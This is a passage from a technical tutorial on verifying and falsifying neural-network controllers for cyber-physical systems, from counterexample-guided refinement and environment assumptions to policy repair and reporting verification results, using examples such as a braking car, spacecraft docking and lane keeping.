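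A verification result still depends on the environment model. In the competition's problem about climbing and descending, a pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations. The tools simplified this by always using the middle acceleration or always using the worst one. When the aircraft began with a vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV all verified safety for the middle acceleration and falsified it for the worst. The model they verified leaves out things real pilots may do. The fifth tool, immrax, assumed that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It found a violation for the single pendulum, which the other four tools had verified.

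These problems are small by the standards of network verification, as no controller has more than a thousand neurons or 12 inputs. The returning tools verified only one more case than in 2024. Most of them failed on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, probably because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps in ten seconds. CORA succeeded only with the start region shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension.

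Spacecraft docking has stayed unsolved for another year. The spacecraft's motion is simple, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of its distance to the target. Simulated runs appear to obey the limit, and JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft obeys it when the starting speeds cover half the required range. For the full range, the tools have found neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it is still unknown whether the controller is safe. Undecided regions may well contain real failures, as most of the ones sampled by König and colleagues did.

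## Choosing what to do when refinement does not settle the question

Several rounds of refinement can leave a team with neither a proof nor a confirmed violation, as has happened with the spacecraft docking problem. The team can then keep refining, assume more about the environment, search only for real failures, or change the policy. Each choice leads to a different guarantee, so anyone who relies on the result needs to know which choice the team made.

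### Signs that the loop has stalled

Every refinement before the last one leads to another counterexample, so a loop that is close to a proof can look much like one that is making no progress. To tell them apart, the team can record, for each round, the first impossible transition, how far the counterexample goes past the safety limit, and how long the solver took.

If successive runs are nearly identical, each refinement is usually too specific. For example, when the car's engineer forbids one refuted speed at a time, each round moves the collision by only a centimetre. *NeuroAbs* warns that a coarse abstraction often leads to many counterexamples and rounds of refinement, and recommends generalising each counterexample before refining. If the runs still barely change, the available predicates or constraints may be unable to express why those runs are impossible.

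Rising solver time is a second warning sign. If each added case doubles the time, a five-minute query will take more than 21 hours after eight more cases. A team can estimate the growth rate from the last few rounds and stop before using up its budget.

The loop also stalls when replays stay undetermined, because nobody knows whether the suspicious transition is impossible. Tightening the model anyway could produce a false proof, like the one for the car whose model had no next state after hard braking. Improving the simulator sometimes settles the question. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, replayed counterexamples for a neural policy that drives behind another car on a highway. In 181 cases in one simulation and 40 in another, the car crashed even under maximum braking, which they had proved safe. The simulator calculated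 motion in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. In almost all of these cases, however, the crash caused by the network remained.

It is best to set a stopping condition before refinement starts. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* includes one in its refinement loop, which splits abstract states until it refutes the counterexample or meets the condition. Before giving up on a region, the team should also simulate some runs from it, in case it contains a real failure.

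### Assuming more about the environment

A new constraint A is a refinement if it removes only behaviour that the real environment cannot produce, and an assumption if it removes behaviour that the environment can produce. If the solver returns UNSAT on the proof obligation for A, then A is a refinement. If it returns SAT with a genuine transition, A is an assumption, and a proof that uses it covers only runs in which every transition satisfies A.

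The same formula can be a refinement for one environment and an assumption for another. The car's equation v′ = max(0, v − a) describes brakes that deliver their full strength. Suppose the proof should also cover wet roads, where they deliver only a fraction b of it:

v′ = max(0, v − b·a)

The original equation is now an assumption about the road. From a start at 9 + t metres and speed 4, the car coasts for a second and then brakes with a commanded strength of 4 − t. After three seconds its position is

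x₃ = 1 + t − (4 − b(4 − t)) = 4b − 3 + t(1 − b)

The lowest value occurs at t = 0, so every start is safe if b is greater than ¾. With b = 0.7, a car that starts at nine metres ends up 0.2 metres beyond the wall. A proof that assumes full braking strength is correct but does not cover this crash.

An assumption hides a real failure when the environment can break it and the policy then fails. A team can look for such failures by removing the assumption and using the solver to search for a run that breaks it and reaches a bad state. If replay confirms the run, the assumption was hiding a real failure. In the car's case, the search also shows how far the assumption can be weakened. This is useful because a proof that requires only b > ¾ covers many more roads than one that requires b = 1.

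In the highway study, Prebet and colleagues found 14,917 regions of counterexamples for their first network and replayed one representative from each. They observed 538 crashes when the car in front followed the simulator's usual driving model, and 3,593 when it made an emergency stop. Assuming that other drivers always behave like the usual model would therefore have hidden many failures. Their own specification assumes that when there are more cars further ahead, each is faster than the one behind it, which is often untrue at the tail of a traffic jam.

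#### A road the car can see coming

Some assumptions reduce false alarms by giving the verifier information that the policy already has. A study of automated lane keeping examined neural controllers in the setting of model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead using a model of the vehicle. The car senses the reference trajectory (the path it should follow) in advance, so the researchers treated it as a preview of upcoming disturbances.

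The method uses a controlled invariant set, a set of states in which some available action can always keep the system. The verifier checks whether the network's action keeps the car inside this set, which is a constraint on the network's inputs and outputs, so it no longer needs to follow the car over many steps. The study falsified three neural controllers within minutes, and found counterexamples even where a network's ordinary performance matched the model predictive controller's. Using the preview also reduced false alarms in the search.

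An earlier paper on the same idea, *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021), helps to explain why. Without a preview, the analysis has to assume that any permitted bend could come next, so it treats as unsafe many states that a car could handle with a preview of the road. The paper computes one safe set for a lane-keeping system without a preview and another for a system with a preview of the next five disturbances, which come from the road's curvature. It then simulates a car from a state that belongs only to the second set. The car stays in its lane when it uses actions permitted by the second set, but leaves the lane at the second time step when it uses those permitted by the first.

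A preview is a refinement if the sensors always report the next stretch of road correctly, because it then excludes only impossible combinations, such as a straight road in the preview followed by a sharp bend. If fog or worn lane markings can make the preview wrong, it is an assumption, and the proof covers only drives on which the preview is right. Replay is still useful here, because an action that takes the car out of the safe set does not necessarily take it out of its lane. Unless the set is the largest possible one, the car may still be able to steer safely from outside it.

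#### Checking an assumption somewhere else

An assumption about one component can become a requirement for another. A lane-keeping controller cannot keep a car in its lane on a curved road at every speed, so its proof has to assume a speed limit. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, divide the driving system into cruise control and lane keeping, and write contracts that state what each part assumes and guarantees. They verify each controller separately against its own safe set, which took minutes. The proofs still assume the driving conditions that the whole system is designed for, but they no longer rely on unverified assumptions about the other controller.

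The deployed system can also monitor its environment. Prebet and colleagues tried a safety filter that is meant to act only where the environment behaves as their model predicts. Their simulator often departed from the model, and checking for this would have switched the filter off in most of the state space, so they relaxed the check. Such a result is a useful warning, because an assumption that fails most of the time can support only a weak guarantee.

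### Giving up proof and searching for failures

When no assumption is acceptable, or the equations are unknown, a team can switch to falsification, which means searching for real violations instead of trying to prove safety. A learned model cannot support a proof, but the team can use one to find possible violations and then test them on the real system.

Kötz and colleagues built a method of this kind, named FalConN. Its loop resembles CEGAR, but spurious runs become training data instead of leading to new constraints:

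1. Run the system with a random input signal and record what happens.
2. Train a neural differential equation on all the recordings. This is a network that outputs the rate at which the state changes, and a numerical solver turns these rates into a predicted run. Any known physics can be included directly.
3. Use symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas, to find a short formula that behaves like the network.
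4. Use an optimiser to find the input signal that violates the requirement most strongly according to the formula.
5. Apply that signal to the real system. If the system violates the requirement, report the run. Otherwise, add the run to the recordings, and go back to step 2.

The formula in step 3 adds some error, but it gives the optimiser exact slopes to follow. For the braking car, suppose the first formula underestimates the brakes and predicts v′ = max(0, v − a/2). From nine metres, it predicts a collision at step 3, one metre beyond the wall, but the real car stops a metre short. The new recording shows that a braking strength of 4 reduces the speed by 4, not 2, so the next formula should fit the brakes better.

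Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on a magnet that a neural network holds above a coil at a height set by the input signal. Under two of the requirements, which differ in tolerance, the magnet must settle near this height within two seconds after straying from it. A third specifies how it must move during the first three seconds. The team ran FalConN ten times on each requirement, with at most ten experiments on the system per run. The table compares it with FReaK, the only competing tool that found a violation in every run for all three requirements. FReaK has two averages because the competition had two settings, one with free input signals and one with signals of a fixed form.

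| Requirement | FalConN: runs with a violation | FalConN: average experiments | FReaK: average experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling, tolerance factor 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 and 37.2 |
| Settling, tolerance factor 0.04 | 10 of 10 | 2.4 | 30.9 and 534.0 |
| Movement in the first three seconds | 6 of 10 | 4.8 | 192.3 and 165.3 |

The paper's abstract describes the saving as "orders of magnitude", which is true of some of these comparisons but not of the first, where FReaK needed fewer experiments. All the results come from one system, whose motion has no sudden switches between modes. The averages also leave out the computing time for training and optimisation, so the method makes most sense when each experiment takes a lot of time or money.

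Four runs of FalConN in the last row ended without a violation, although the system does violate the requirement, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. The most common cause of extra rounds was the optimiser failing to finish properly, rather than the learned model. Sometimes an unfinished optimisation still produced a signal that made the real system fail. Kötz and colleagues did not count these signals as successes, to keep the comparison between methods fair, but an engineer looking for faults should keep them, since the failures are real.

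Refinement of learned models is about a decade old. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that groups recorded states of a system by predicates and estimates the probability of moving from one group to another. If the resulting model violates the property, a statistical test limits the chance that the counterexample is spurious. If the test rejects the counterexample, a machine-learning classifier supplies a new predicate. If the model satisfies the property, the method returns the model with the result, because the result depends on the model being correct. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a real water treatment system with 25 sensors, for which they had no precise model.

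### Changing the policy

A team that controls the policy can replace it with one that is easier to verify. In the earlier docking study, for example, Mandal and colleagues obtained proofs after shrinking their network and changing its reward. The guarantee then applies only to the new policy, and the question about the old one remains open.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) combines training and refinement in one loop. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the lower and upper bounds of the current box instead of the exact state. Every state in a box therefore leads to the same action, which the verifier can find by running the network once. An optimiser computes the range of states this action can lead to, and the model includes a transition to every box that overlaps the range. A model checker then searches the finite graph. If a property fails in some box,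 the tool cuts that box in half along the variables in the property and trains the network again on the new boxes.

In this approach, splitting a box changes the policy as well as the model, since the network can act differently in the two halves. As with Bak and Tran's rounding, the proof applies only if the deployed system looks up the box before each decision. Verification takes about as long for a large network as for a small one. For one property of the mountain car task, it took 29 seconds with 200 neurons per layer, while the tool Verisig 2.0 took about an hour for a conventionally trained network of the same size.

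Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and property from six control tasks, and Trainify produced a verified policy in all of them. Of the 16 conventional counterparts, Verisig 2.0 verified eight, could not decide two, and did not support the properties in the other six. Simulation found violations in three of the conventional cases and none in Trainify's, and the rewards were similar. The comparison's design explains some of this advantage, because Trainify keeps training until verification succeeds, whereas the conventional networks had only one attempt.

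The successor ranges are worth checking before relying on such a proof, because a general numerical optimiser can miss the true maximum and leave real successors out of the range. The paper's example gives 0.0165 as the highest next speed from one box, but the printed formula gives about 0.0189 for the box's position 0.2 and speed 0.02. This may only be an error in the example, but a model built with the smaller number would leave out some real successors.

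#### Repairing an existing policy

Repair starts from a trained policy and aims to keep most of its behaviour. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, collect start states from which the policy fails, adjust the policy until runs from all of them are safe, and search for more. Testing every small adjustment by simulation would take too long, so they train a second network, the safety critic, to predict how close a run from a given state will come to a violation. They correct the critic so that it predicts the known failures, then adjust the policy until the critic predicts safety, and repeat both steps as needed.

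The critic can forget old failures while it learns new ones, so the policy may return to its original behaviour and the loop may never end. Keeping earlier unsafe runs in the training data prevents this cycle, but the repair is still not guaranteed to finish in general. Boetius and Leue leave experiments for future work. They also assume that every counterexample is genuine. If a verifier with a loose environment model supplied a spurious one, there would be nothing to repair, and the policy would still lack a proof.

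ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, makes smaller changes. It works on policies that assign one action to each cell of a divided state space. When the analysis reaches a possible violation, the method looks for other actions that lead to a safe continuation. If it finds none, it goes back one step and tries again with a longer continuation, so the repair can change a decision made well before the violation. The finished patch changes the policy only in the chosen cells. The search always ends, and Kresse and colleagues used it to repair policies for cruise control, docking and driving in two dimensions.

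#### What training on spurious cases costs

Trainify does not check whether its counterexamples are real. Jin and colleagues explain that the check is difficult because a box alone does not identify the start state that led to it. They accept the extra rounds of training and verification that result, and argue that the finer boxes improve performance.

The consequences can be worse when the environment model is at fault. The car's loose model does not depend on the network's output, so it contains the same false collision for every policy, and retraining cannot remove it. Training that penalised this collision might teach the car to brake immediately and stop far from the wall, but the solver would still return SAT.

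*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that without a good starting policy, even real counterexamples accumulate faster than training can eliminate them, and the training fails. Its remedy is to train a nearly working policy first and use counterexamples only for the final corrections. Kresse and colleagues note that retraining changes a policy everywhere and may therefore introduce new failures.

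For these reasons, a team should replay counterexamples before training on them, and verify the policy again afterwards. Prebet and colleagues trained a second, smaller network in a simulation where other cars often made emergency stops. It completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. Verification still found 11,059 counterexample regions, and replaying one representative from each produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. (These numbers are not directly comparable with those for the first network, because the specification had changed.)

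A team can also leave the network unchanged and override its unsafe actions. Prebet and colleagues did this for their first network, which had crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs behind a braking car. One filter replaced any action that failed a safety check with a fallback, and another chose the network's highest-ranked action among those that passed. With either filter, the car never crashed in 1,000 runs, and the average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The safety proof behind the check covers the network and filter together, and it holds only while the other car stays within the limits of the model.

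### Reporting the result

A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" means little without the conditions behind it. A short report can state them in five entries:

- *Environment model:* the constraints, and how the team established that they include all real behaviour.
- *Assumptions:* everything the result needs that the real environment could break.
- *Horizon:* the number of steps covered, or the invariant that covers runs of any length.
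- *Verdict:* proved safe, violation confirmed, no violation found, or undetermined. A search without a proof can never justify "proved safe".
- *Replay result:* what happened to each counterexample, which policy the team ran, and which simulator and time step it used.

Here is the report for the braking car, next to one for the same car on a wet road. Both use the policy a = ReLU(9 − x).

| Entry | Full braking strength | Wet road, 70 per cent of braking strength |
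|---|---|---|
| Environment model | x′ = x − v and 0 ≤ v′ ≤ max(0, v − a); the proof obligation returned UNSAT | x′ = x − v and v′ = max(0, v − 0.7a), exact |
| Assumptions | Start at 9 to 10 metres and speed 4; exact position readings; brakes deliver at least the commanded strength | Start at 9 to 10 metres and speed 4; exact position readings; brakes deliver exactly 70 per cent |
| Horizon | Unlimited, by the invariant x − v ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 4 | Three seconds |
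| Verdict | Proved safe; the car stays at least one metre from the wall | Violation confirmed |
| Replay result | One counterexample, from an earlier and looser model, not reproduced: the speed after the second step was 1 instead of 4, and the car stopped one metre from the wall | Reproduced with the exact equations in one-second steps: from 9 metres, the car passes through 5 and 1 and ends 0.2 metres beyond the wall |
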